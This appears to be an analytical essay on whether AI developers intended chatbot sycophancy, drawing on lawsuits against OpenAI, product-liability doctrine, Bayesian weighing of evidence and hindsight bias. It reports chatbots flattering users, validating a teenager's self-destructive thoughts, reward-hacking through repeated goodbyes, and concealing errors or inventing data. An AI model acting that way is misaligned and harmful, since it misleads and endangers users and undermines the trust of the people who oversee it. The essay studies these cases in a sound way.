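Relabelling is easy because one training signal can produce both the behaviour that users love and the behaviour that harms them. The developer can call the first warmth and the second sycophancy. Meta's engineers made a similar division when they welcomed their chatbot's cheerfulness and called its repeated goodbyes reward hacking. Such a division may be right, but a judge should ask whether the developer can describe the difference in advance or identifies it only after seeing which responses cause trouble.

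In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to fend off Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, the *Journal* article that Low reposted, explains that these signals include one-click feedback from users, and that relying on them had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). According to the article, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now enjoy the benefits. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review.

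Altman may be right, since a company can use a risky signal safely once it understands the risk. But OpenAI has now explained in public how user feedback can favour agreeable responses. If a model trained this way becomes sycophantic again, OpenAI would struggle to say that it hadn't known of the risk, though it might still be able to say that it hadn't intended the result.

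## How courts and regulators judge intended design

A court can hold a developer responsible for a flattering chatbot without deciding whether the developer intended the flattery. American law recognises several levels of fault, so a plaintiff who can't prove that a company intended a harm may still be able to prove that it knew of the risk, or should have known. Some product defect claims require no proof of state of mind.

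### Grades of intent

In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code as a template for state criminal laws. Its four levels of fault roughly correspond to whether a person aimed at a result, accepted it or did not foresee it.

| Level of fault | The person's state of mind | Closest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result was their "conscious object" | Aimed at |
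| Knowledge | They were aware that the result was practically certain | Accepted |
| Recklessness | They consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result | Accepted |
| Negligence | They should have been aware of such a risk but weren't | Unforeseen, but blameworthy |

Recklessness is narrower than acceptance because it requires an unjustifiable risk. A developer that knowingly tolerates a little flattery to get much better medical answers has accepted the flattery but may not have been reckless.

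The code also treats most wilful blindness as knowledge. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false.

Tort law, which covers civil claims for injuries, defines intent more broadly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, people intend a consequence if they act in order to produce it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. The best-known example is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), in which a five-year-old boy moved a lawn chair and a woman fell when she tried to sit where it had been. The trial judge found that the boy hadn't meant to hurt her. Washington's Supreme Court sent the case back for the judge to decide whether the boy had known with substantial certainty that she would try to sit there, since that knowledge would be enough for intent. By this definition, Bratman's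 Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children in the school.

A developer that knows an update flatters nearly everyone, and releases it anyway, would therefore intend the flattery. But people sue over injuries, and flattery injures few of the people who receive it. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and each has a one in ten million chance of serious harm. The probability that nobody is harmed is

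$$(1-10^{-7})^{5\times 10^{8}}\approx e^{-50},$$

which is practically zero. If that were enough for intent, every large carmaker would intend road deaths. The Restatement's commentary avoids this result by limiting substantial certainty to cases where the defendant knows that a particular person, or someone in a small group in one place, will be hurt. Knowing that some unidentified user will come to harm is usually a matter for recklessness, negligence or product liability.

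The words lawyers use for these levels can be misleading. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI seeks penalties for "willful" violations of the state's consumer protection law, which covers companies that "knew or should have known" that their conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company could therefore commit a willful violation through negligence. TIME (2025) reported that lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, had changed their case against OpenAI from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. According to the same article, they would have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them, which the Model Penal Code calls recklessness.

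### Departing from a design or following a bad one

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* lists three grounds for it: a manufacturing defect, a design defect and a failure to warn. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product law defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's "intended design", even though the maker took all possible care. For example, a car has a manufacturing defect if its brakes fail because a worker forgot a bolt. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. A car's design is defective if every car of that model has brakes too weak to stop it.

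The complaint that "the model drifted" resembles a manufacturing defect claim, and the complaint that "you trained it to do this" resembles a design defect claim. Neither claim requires the injured person to show that anyone at the company wanted the harm.

Which claim fits a chatbot depends on what counts as its intended design. The hypothetical chatbot departs far from its design if that design is the developer's written rule. If the design is instead the training recipe, whose approval reward favoured even more agreement than the chatbot shows, the chatbot turned out much as designed and the fault lies in the recipe.

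In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court said a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the manufacturer's intended result or from other supposedly identical units. Comparing units seldom helps with a chatbot, because an update that makes it flatter users usually reaches everyone in the same form, though a software fault that corrupted the model on one group of servers would be an exception. The other test compares the chatbot with what its developer intended, and a published rule such as "Don't be sycophantic" would be useful evidence of that intent.

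A developer's disavowal could therefore help the people suing it. A company that says it never intended the flattery supplies evidence that its product departed from the intended design, and it can't defeat a manufacturing-defect claim by showing that it was careful. If it replies that the model behaved as designed, it has to defend the design. This argument is untested, and a court might decide that training on a badly chosen reward is a design choice, whatever the written rules require. The Raine family's lawyers and Florida's attorney general both argue that OpenAI's design was bad, and neither has included a manufacturing-defect claim.

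*Barker* also gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second route matters especially for AI because the developer has the training records. The developer may lose if it can't or won't explain why it gave user approval so much weight.

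Records like those of Meta's experiment with heart reactions would be valuable evidence to both sides in such a case, even if neither knew whether the engineers cared about users. A plaintiff could present the versions that gave hearts less weight as alternative designs, and the company could use the measured gains in hearts to argue that users would have lost something they valued with those designs.

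Courts first have to decide whether product law applies to chatbots. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that classifying a chatbot as a product subjects it to a large body of existing law, which some consider highly punitive. In an early test, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide sued the maker of Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than its ideas or expression. A legal commentary on Mondaq, more cautiously, says the ruling left the question open and adds that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

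Chambers describes a trend of courts asking whether a feature works like a component of an ordinary product. This test suits a memory setting, which someone built and switched on. It is less clear how the test applies to sycophancy, because a tendency to agree is spread through a model's responses and is harder to separate from what the model expresses.

### Intended purpose and intended use

Other laws regulate products according to their intended use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a seller's "objective intent", which it can also infer from a product's design and the circumstances in which it is sold.

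| Evidence | EU "intended purpose" | FDA "intended use" |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and advertising | Counts | Counts |
| How the product is designed | Counts if the provider's documents specify the use | Counts |
| The seller knows that people use it for something else | Doesn't change the purpose, but may make the use a foreseeable misuse | Can count, but isn't enough by itself when doctors prescribe an approved product for an unapproved use |

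The definitions can give different results for the same chatbot. Suppose a company's documents describe its product as a tool for work and study, but the company trains it to be warm, makes it remember users' troubles, and receives letters from people who rely on it for comfort. Emotional support isn't the intended purpose under the European definition, but it might be under an approach like the FDA's, which is closer to revealed intent. The FDA's rules cover medical products, not chatbots in general.

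The European definition of intended purpose also counts advertising, which limits a company's control over how its product is classified. Florida alleges that OpenAI's social media posts promote ChatGPT for managing users' healthcare. If a company did that while its terms of use disclaimed medical advice, the disclaimer wouldn't by itself determine the product's intended purpose.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation also relies less on intent. Article 5 prohibits certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An explanatory recital adds that the provider need not have intended the harm. But the article covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and lawyers could disagree about whether "purposefully" applies when a model has learned to manipulate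 people from a reward that nobody designed for that purpose.

In 1996 the FDA concluded that cigarette manufacturers intended nicotine's effects on the body, even though their advertising made no claims about those effects. Part of its evidence was the manufacturers' conduct. Their own research and their control of nicotine levels showed that they had designed cigarettes to deliver an active dose. The Supreme Court invalidated the agency's rules in 2000 because Congress hadn't given the FDA authority over tobacco, but the FDA's reasoning about intent remains a useful model for judging chatbots. A company that studied which responses made users dependent, and then adjusted its training to produce more of them, would have shown its intent even if it never mentioned dependence in public.

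### The Raine family's case

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his most self-destructive thoughts, and that his death was the predictable result of deliberate design choices.

The plaintiffs' best evidence of deliberate choice is two changes to OpenAI's written rules. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that five days before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation, while also telling it not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

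If this account is right, OpenAI could hardly describe ChatGPT's willingness to keep talking about suicide as drift. OpenAI's reason for the change is open to dispute. The family's lawyers say it wanted engagement, but a designer might also have worried that a flat refusal would leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. OpenAI could also have intended the conversation to continue without intending the model to validate a plan for suicide.

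The lawyers also argue that OpenAI could have built a safer product, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics and could have ended dangerous conversations in the same way. This argument supports a claim of defective design but does not show what anyone at OpenAI intended.

The lawyers' evidence of knowledge is unusual because it concerns one user. They allege that OpenAI's automatic moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If a company knows whatever its software records, OpenAI had warning about a particular person, which the Restatement's commentary requires for substantial certainty. If it knows only what its staff know, the scores are evidence of what it could have found out, and so support a finding of negligence. Even on the first view, a warning does not amount to certainty, and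 by the lawyers' own account the system gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm score of zero.

OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" referred to the update of 25 April 2025, but Adam died on 11 April. Edelson PC quote the admission as if it described the model he used. Altman's remark that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic is more relevant, because it covered the version released in late March.

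Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also listed "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes. Unforeseeable use would be the better defence, since a manufacturer generally has to design for uses it can foresee as well as those it intends, but teenagers confiding in a chatbot seems easy to foresee.

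State of mind could affect how much OpenAI pays in damages. California allows punitive damages for malice, which includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A company owes them only if an officer, director or managing agent acted that way or authorised or approved the conduct. In a case about the April update, it would therefore matter whether an executive had read the reported Slack channel on sycophancy.

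By early 2026 the court hadn't ruled on whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death, according to the commentary on Mondaq. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the people suing, filed three more in October and expects them to join the group. Those suits include claims of negligence and of deliberately encouraging suicide, and a jury could accept the first claim and reject the second on the same evidence.

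### Florida's claim that sycophancy is a feature

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state's Attorney General calls sycophancy a "design feature" and alleges that OpenAI purposely made ChatGPT reluctant to tell users "No". The alleged aim was to keep people talking, which would give OpenAI more training data and help it sell more expensive subscriptions.

Much of the evidence for this concerns how ChatGPT behaves. Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also cites a former OpenAI safety researcher's study of ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks, a Canadian man whom ChatGPT allegedly convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT behaved this way with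 Brooks. The high rate of "yes" in the *Post* analysis is harder to interpret, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions. To argue that OpenAI intended the behaviour, Florida relies mostly on the fact that OpenAI profits from longer conversations. That would also be true if OpenAI had only accepted the flattery or failed to foresee it.

If sycophancy were an ordinary feature, someone should have decided to add it, and it should have a release date. The two complaints disagree on that date. Florida says that OpenAI rolled it out in 2025, while the Raine family's lawyers say that heightened sycophancy came with GPT-4o in May 2024. Memory is a clearer example of a feature, because both complaints allege that OpenAI introduced it in 2024 and turned it on by default.

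Florida alleges that Altman pushed GPT-4o's launch without enough safety review, despite warnings from OpenAI's own scientists. This allegation fits recklessness or negligence better than purpose. The complaint describes the way ChatGPT befriends adolescents as reckless "at very best" and wilful at worst, and it includes claims for negligence, gross negligence and defective design. Florida could fail to show that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter users and still win on any of these claims.

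OpenAI responded to the suit by saying it was "committed to getting this right", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Florida prosecutors are also criminally investigating ChatGPT's conversations with a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. In a separate civil suit over that shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

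### What the states are asking for

State officials had warned the industry before they sued OpenAI. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and other AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). A company that received the letter would struggle to claim later that it hadn't known of the risk, though the letter doesn't prove that any company's chatbot was sycophantic.

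In June 2026 a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, puts their number at 42. The subpoena's subjects, as quoted by Goddard (2026) in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, include advertising, "user engagement and retention" and "model sycophancy". A subpoena is a demand for records, not an accusation, and OpenAI said it would engage constructively with the states.

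The records could settle questions that the public evidence can't. If flattery never appears in OpenAI's retention reports, and return visits never appear in its work on sycophancy, that would suggest that staff treated them as separate matters. If managers discussed how much retention they would lose by reducing flattery, a record of that discussion would show that they knew about the trade-off, and their decision would show which they put first.

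On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly under consumer protection laws. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which earned users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous advice. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. The states could prove this by showing that what OpenAI told customers was false, without showing why ChatGPT became agreeable.

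Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers and that they use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average. A low average can still include some teenagers with the heavy use that worries the states. If one teenager in fifty spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

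### What Meta's settlement leaves open

The states have already pursued similar claims about engagement against Meta. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The deal ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state.

The size of the settlement is poor evidence of what Meta intended. A defendant that saw a one-in-five chance of losing $100 billion would face an expected loss of $20 billion, so it could sensibly pay $18 billion even if it believed it had done nothing wrong. The settlement also sets no precedent that engagement features are defective, and the measures Meta accepted don't bind OpenAI.

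A jury's verdict against a company is better evidence, but how much better depends on what the jurors had to decide. A verdict of negligence means the jurors thought the company should have been more careful. Punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, but malice can mean consciously disregarding a danger without wanting to cause harm.

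## Combining the evidence into a verdict

Someone judging a developer outside court can estimate how likely it is that the developer aimed at a behaviour, accepted it or didn't foresee it, and can revise those estimates when new records appear, whereas a jury has to accept or reject each claim. The procedure is to name the behaviour, establish the date of the decision, list the evidence with its dates, weigh it, and state a verdict along with what would change it.

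### Naming the behaviour and dating the evidence

"Sycophancy" is too broad a name. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o praised bad ideas, tried to prolong conversations and encouraged some dangerous decisions, and evidence about one of these behaviors may be of little use in judging the others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. "Praises business ideas that most people would call bad" is a better description, because testers can count how often it happens.

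The date of a decision matters because developers learn more over time. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, so nothing its managers learned over the weekend could have influenced the launch. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started the full rollback to the March version. The rollback was a separate decision and needs its own verdict, because by then managers knew much more.

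| Date | Evidence | Bearing on the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI's rule against sycophancy is public | Shows the official aim |
| March 2025 | Users' strange emails reach Altman | A reason to check the next version |
| Before 24 April | Testers object to the new version | Shows what some staff had noticed |
| 27–28 April | OpenAI changes the instructions and starts the rollback | Indirect, since the outcry had begun |
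| 2 May | OpenAI calls the behaviour unintended | Almost none as a denial, more in its details |
| October 2025 | A memo sets a target for daily users | Very little, but it bears on later decisions |

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the arithmetic for weighing such a list. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, illustrates it with a juror who thinks there is a 25% chance that a defendant committed a murder, or odds of 1 to 3. A witness then claims to have seen the killing. If the juror thinks this testimony is six times as likely when the defendant is guilty as when the defendant is innocent, the odds rise sixfold to 6 to 3, a probability of two thirds. Testimony equally likely either way would leave the odds unchanged.

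With three explanations, the rule is

$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,L_i}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,L_j}.$$

The prior $P(H_i)$ is the probability of explanation $H_i$ before considering the evidence. The likelihood $L_i$ is the probability of seeing all the evidence $E$ if $H_i$ is true. If the items of evidence are independent once we assume $H_i$, then $L_i$ is the product of their separate likelihoods.

The numbers below are illustrative. The case resembles the GPT-4o update, but the figures are not estimates of what happened at OpenAI.

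| | Aimed at | Accepted | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The developer has a written rule against the behaviour | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It releases the model over testers' unease | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| It publicly disavows the behaviour | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| It begins a rollback within three days | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Product of the column | 0.0228 | 0.1277 | 0.0547 |
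| Probability after the evidence | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The products add up to 0.2052, and dividing each by this total gives the last row. "Accepted" comes out highest mainly because the developer launched despite the testers' concerns. A developer that foresaw no problem would usually have stopped to investigate those concerns, so launching anyway counts heavily against "unforeseen". The written rule and the quick rollback count against "aimed at".

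The disavowal multiplied every column by 0.95, and the division cancelled that factor, so deleting the row would not change the verdict.

Now suppose someone finds a memo, dated before release, which shows that staff had measured the behaviour and managers had accepted it. The likelihood of finding such a memo might be 0.6 if the developer either aimed at the behaviour or accepted it, and 0.02 if the developer didn't foresee it. (The 0.02 allows for a memo that the people approving the launch never read.) The probabilities of "aimed at", "accepted" and "unforeseen" become about 0.15, 0.84 and 0.01. The memo almost eliminates "unforeseen" but doesn't help to separate the other two, so "accepted" is still 5.6 times as likely as "aimed at".

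Separating those two requires a different document, such as a memo recommending this version *because* its flattery brought users back. If the likelihoods of such a memo were 0.3, 0.02 and 0.001, the probability of "aimed at" would rise from 0.11 to 0.72.

Failing to find a memo can also be evidence. If investigators searched all the developer's records for the memo about measurement and found nothing, the likelihoods would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.98, and "unforeseen" would be slightly more probable than "accepted" (0.47 to 0.45). Nobody can draw that inference about a company whose records are still private.

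Judges will also disagree about the priors, so it is worth trying several.

| Priors (aimed at, accepted, unforeseen) | After the original evidence | After adding the memo about measurement |
|---|---|---|
| As above: 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.11, 0.62, 0.27 | 0.15, 0.84, 0.01 |
| Equal: one third each | 0.20, 0.56, 0.24 | 0.26, 0.73, 0.01 |
| Suspicious: 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.43, 0.40, 0.17 | 0.51, 0.48, 0.01 |
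| Trusting: 0.05, 0.15, 0.8 | 0.03, 0.29, 0.67 | 0.10, 0.84, 0.06 |

The suspicious and trusting judges still disagree widely after seeing the original evidence. After reading the memo, both believe the developer foresaw the behaviour, but they still disagree about whether the developer wanted it. On the original evidence, "aimed at" is more probable than "accepted" only for a judge who initially thought it more than 2.8 times as probable. Anyone who concludes "aimed at" from that evidence should therefore be able to defend such a prior.

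The likelihoods are just as open to argument. A developer that wanted flattery might also have withdrawn a version that was being mocked, so 0.3 may be too low for the likelihood of the rollback under "aimed at". Doubling it to 0.6 raises the probability of "aimed at" from 0.11 to 0.20, but "accepted" is still the most likely at 0.56.

### Verdicts on four behaviours

No calculation is needed to conclude that Chai intended to lengthen conversations, because its researchers named engagement as their goal and acted accordingly. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million examples and found that more data produced longer conversations. Having the chatbot draft eight replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, but they kept four because of the cost and the delay. They normally ran the month-long retention test only on a system that had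 beaten the previous best on conversation length. People who look for ways to get a result, measure it and use it to choose between options intend that result. This verdict applies to the length of conversations, but not to whatever the chatbot said to prolong them.

Meta's engineers intended their chatbot's bubbly tone, and their handling of response length strengthens that verdict. Han and colleagues knew that training can make responses longer for no good reason, so they checked beforehand that their reward model had little preference for length. After training, average length had changed by only 1% or 2%. They kept an unwanted preference for length out of the reward but left in the preference for cheerfulness, which was part of the reason they chose hearts.

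The chatbot's habit of saying "bye" is harder to judge, because its developers knew before training that farewells scored well but may not have expected the chatbot to overuse them. Han and colleagues point out that the effects of a signal like this are harder to interpret because users, not researchers, define what it rewards. "Unforeseen" is a reasonable verdict for the period before training, though the farewells the developers had seen were a warning. After the live test, they knew that the moderate version said "bye" more often and still preferred it, so they had accepted the smaller increase by then, though they treated the aggressive version's repeated goodbyes as a fault.

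GPT-4o's flattery is the most disputed case. The reading most favourable to OpenAI is that it combined several changes that had each looked good, got good results from tests and users, and misjudged a vague complaint about tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who uncovered much of the evidence against the company, write that OpenAI destabilised some users "inadvertently". They also report that its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for signs of distress. That would help explain how OpenAI missed the worst conversations, though it may also have been careless not to look.

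The states suing OpenAI read the evidence differently. They argue that the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show the company was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI's actions support this reading. The company tracked return visits closely, chose a version that increased them despite its own experts' objections, and then went back to another version that its chief executive called sycophantic. But no public document shows that anyone at OpenAI knew users came back because of the flattery, and the company later trained GPT-5 to flatter less.

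A third reading is that OpenAI knew the update praised people too much but cared more about its other results. How plausible this is depends heavily on what the testers said. If they reported only that the model felt slightly off, a developer that foresaw no flattery might easily have launched anyway. Raising the likelihood of that in the worked example from 0.2 to 0.5 gives "unforeseen" a probability of 0.48 and "accepted" 0.44. If the testers discussed sycophancy by name, as three employees told the reporters, 0.2 is about right or even too high.

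The employees' account is specific and compatible with OpenAI's own. The best verdict for now is therefore that OpenAI accepted the model's excessive praise (moderate confidence) but did not foresee that the model would encourage someone to stop taking medication. If it turned out that the Slack messages were sent after the launch, or never reached anyone with a say in it, the better verdict would be that the praise was unforeseen too.

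### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reports experiments, first published in 1975, in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkas of Nepal, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students also learned which outcome had supposedly occurred. Those who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% among those who read no outcome. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely, and on average it roughly doubled the odds students gave that outcome.

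Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students read that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. Those who believed the British had won thought this highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won did not. Similarly, a Slack channel about sycophancy can look like a decisive warning once everyone knows what happened next.

Fischhoff's result suggests roughly halving the odds to correct for hindsight. If a judge who knows about the outcry thinks there was an even chance of foreseeing it, the corrected chance is one in three. The true correction could be smaller, since FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. The wider evidence for hindsight bias is stronger. *Hindsight Evidence* cites reviews covering 122 and 95 studies, and one of the reviews concluded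 that the bias occurs under some conditions.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested hindsight bias on a question of negligence. A city had to decide whether to pay $100,000 a year for a winter drawbridge operator to prevent a $1 million flood. This was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Among 25 students who considered the question in advance, 24% would have hired the operator. Among 51 who learned that a flood had happened, 57% held the city liable for not hiring one. A judge warned half of this second group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference.

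Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier attempts to reduce the bias worked when people had to state reasons for other outcomes, rather than just think about them. Someone judging the April update should therefore write down how it might have gone well. For example, users might have been rewarding better help with coding, or the testers might have been reacting to a harmless change of style.

The outcome still counts as evidence. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a federal appeals court held that jurors shouldn't hear that a driver shot by a police officer had been unarmed, because the officer hadn't known this when he fired. Dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide whether the driver had really moved as if reaching for a weapon. *Hindsight Evidence* mostly sides with the dissenters, because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. By the same reasoning,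 the fact that users quickly noticed GPT-4o's flattery is fair evidence that a simple test would have caught it, but much weaker evidence that anyone had noticed it before the launch.

A verdict is probably biased by hindsight if it can't be supported without facts dated after the release. Another sign of hindsight is treating a vague remark, such as that a model felt "slightly off", as if the speaker had identified the fault.

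### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihoods is safe only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight state suits of October 2026 share the same counsel and contain large identical passages. If one complaint would double the odds that OpenAI wanted flattery, eight independent complaints would multiply them by 256, but eight near-copies would only about double them. Even doubling is generous, because lawyers can make an allegation whether or not it is true. A complaint that quotes OpenAI's admissions adds no evidence beyond the admissions themselves.

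Double counting can also favour the developer. Suppose a judge treats the rollback, an apology and a promise of new tests as three separate items, each with the rollback's likelihoods. In the worked example, the probability of "unforeseen" then rises from 0.27 to 0.48, although all three were responses to the same few days of ridicule. Tracing each item to the event or document it came from will expose most of these repetitions.

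### Documents that someone selected

Leaked and litigated documents are a biased sample of what a company's staff were thinking. The states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy, child safety and health data, according to Tech Times. Investigators choose subjects where they already suspect a problem, so they will find many worried messages about sycophancy and few about faults that staff feared just as much but that never occurred.

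In a large company, somebody will have predicted almost anything. Suppose 2,000 employees each have a one in a thousand chance of writing a warning about a particular fault. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-0.999^{2000}\approx 0.86.$$

A single warning is weak evidence that the company as a whole foresaw the fault. It is much stronger evidence if the person who wrote it was responsible for that behaviour, if the people approving the launch read it, or if staff raised few other concerns about the same model. Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI decided what to include in its account of the April update, and Meta decided to publish its experiment.

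If nobody can say how a set of documents was chosen, or what share of the whole it represents, a judge should give it less weight.

### From "profitable" to "intended"

Flattery that brings users back is about equally profitable under all three explanations, so the profit, like the disavowal, should barely change the verdict.

Profit affects the prior because it gives the developer a motive. The prior of 0.2 for "aimed at" would be far too high for ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which had no known commercial use. A judge who has already raised the prior because flattery is profitable can't count the profit again as evidence.

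One can check for this mistake by removing everything from the argument except the company's gain and seeing whether the conclusion still seems as certain. If it does, anyone using the argument would also condemn a developer that had honestly tried to prevent the behaviour and failed.

### Recording the result

A record of drift should give the change from each baseline separately. The invented chatbot is 40 points above the written rule, 25 above the previous version and 5 below the maximum of the approval reward. The average of these, 20 points, isn't the change from any of the three baselines.

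Each baseline should date from before the release. If the developer relaxed its rule a month later to allow agreement with 30% of false claims, drift measured against the new rule would fall from 40 points to 15 even though the chatbot hadn't changed. The record should also keep the verdict on intent separate from the measurements, since people who disagree about the verdict can still agree on the measurements.

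Developers have begun to keep more systematic records of failures. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes six cases in which OpenAI's models concealed errors or invented data, and the company's plan for disclosing later cases. Staff write reports like these after something has gone wrong, so the reports help show what a developer knew from then on, but not what it had expected.

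Logs of reward weights are more useful for judging intent. Meta's published weights show exactly how much more emphasis each version gave to hearts. A good log would also record the date of every change, the reason for it, and how widely each signal's scores vary. Without the score ranges, a log could make a powerful signal look minor. When a developer adds its signals together, a weight of 0.1 on scores that range over 10 points can matter as much as a weight of 1 on scores that range over 1 point.

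Launch memos should record who approved the release, what the testers objected to, which other versions the developer rejected, and why it thought users preferred the one it released. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch and to explain known limitations even when announcing small updates. A judge can use a published limitation as dated evidence of something the developer foresaw.

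The most valuable record would be a developer's written prediction of how a model will behave. If the invented chatbot's developer had predicted that agreement with false claims would rise from 20% to 25%, it would have accepted 5 points of the eventual 25-point rise and failed to foresee the other 20. Developers can make such predictions for at least some behaviours, since Meta's reward model could predict which chatbots would earn more hearts.

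Predictions would help developers too. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who see the past as unsurprising can face many surprises later. A team that decides afterwards that a fault was obvious may not realise how bad it is at spotting faults in advance. A record of its old predictions would show how many it had missed.

A series of wrong predictions in the same direction can be better evidence of intent than a single one. If a developer's errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of underestimating flattery ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024. A developer with that record either has failed to correct a poor method or has been recording lower predictions than it actually believed.

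Staff may be reluctant to write predictions that could end up in court, or may write ones too vague to be wrong, such as that the rate of false agreement will be between 0% and 100%. Predictions that vague should not count as forecasts. A developer could prevent later disputes about dates by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its predictions on the day of release. The fingerprint would keep the predictions private but let anyone who later obtained them confirm that nobody had altered them.
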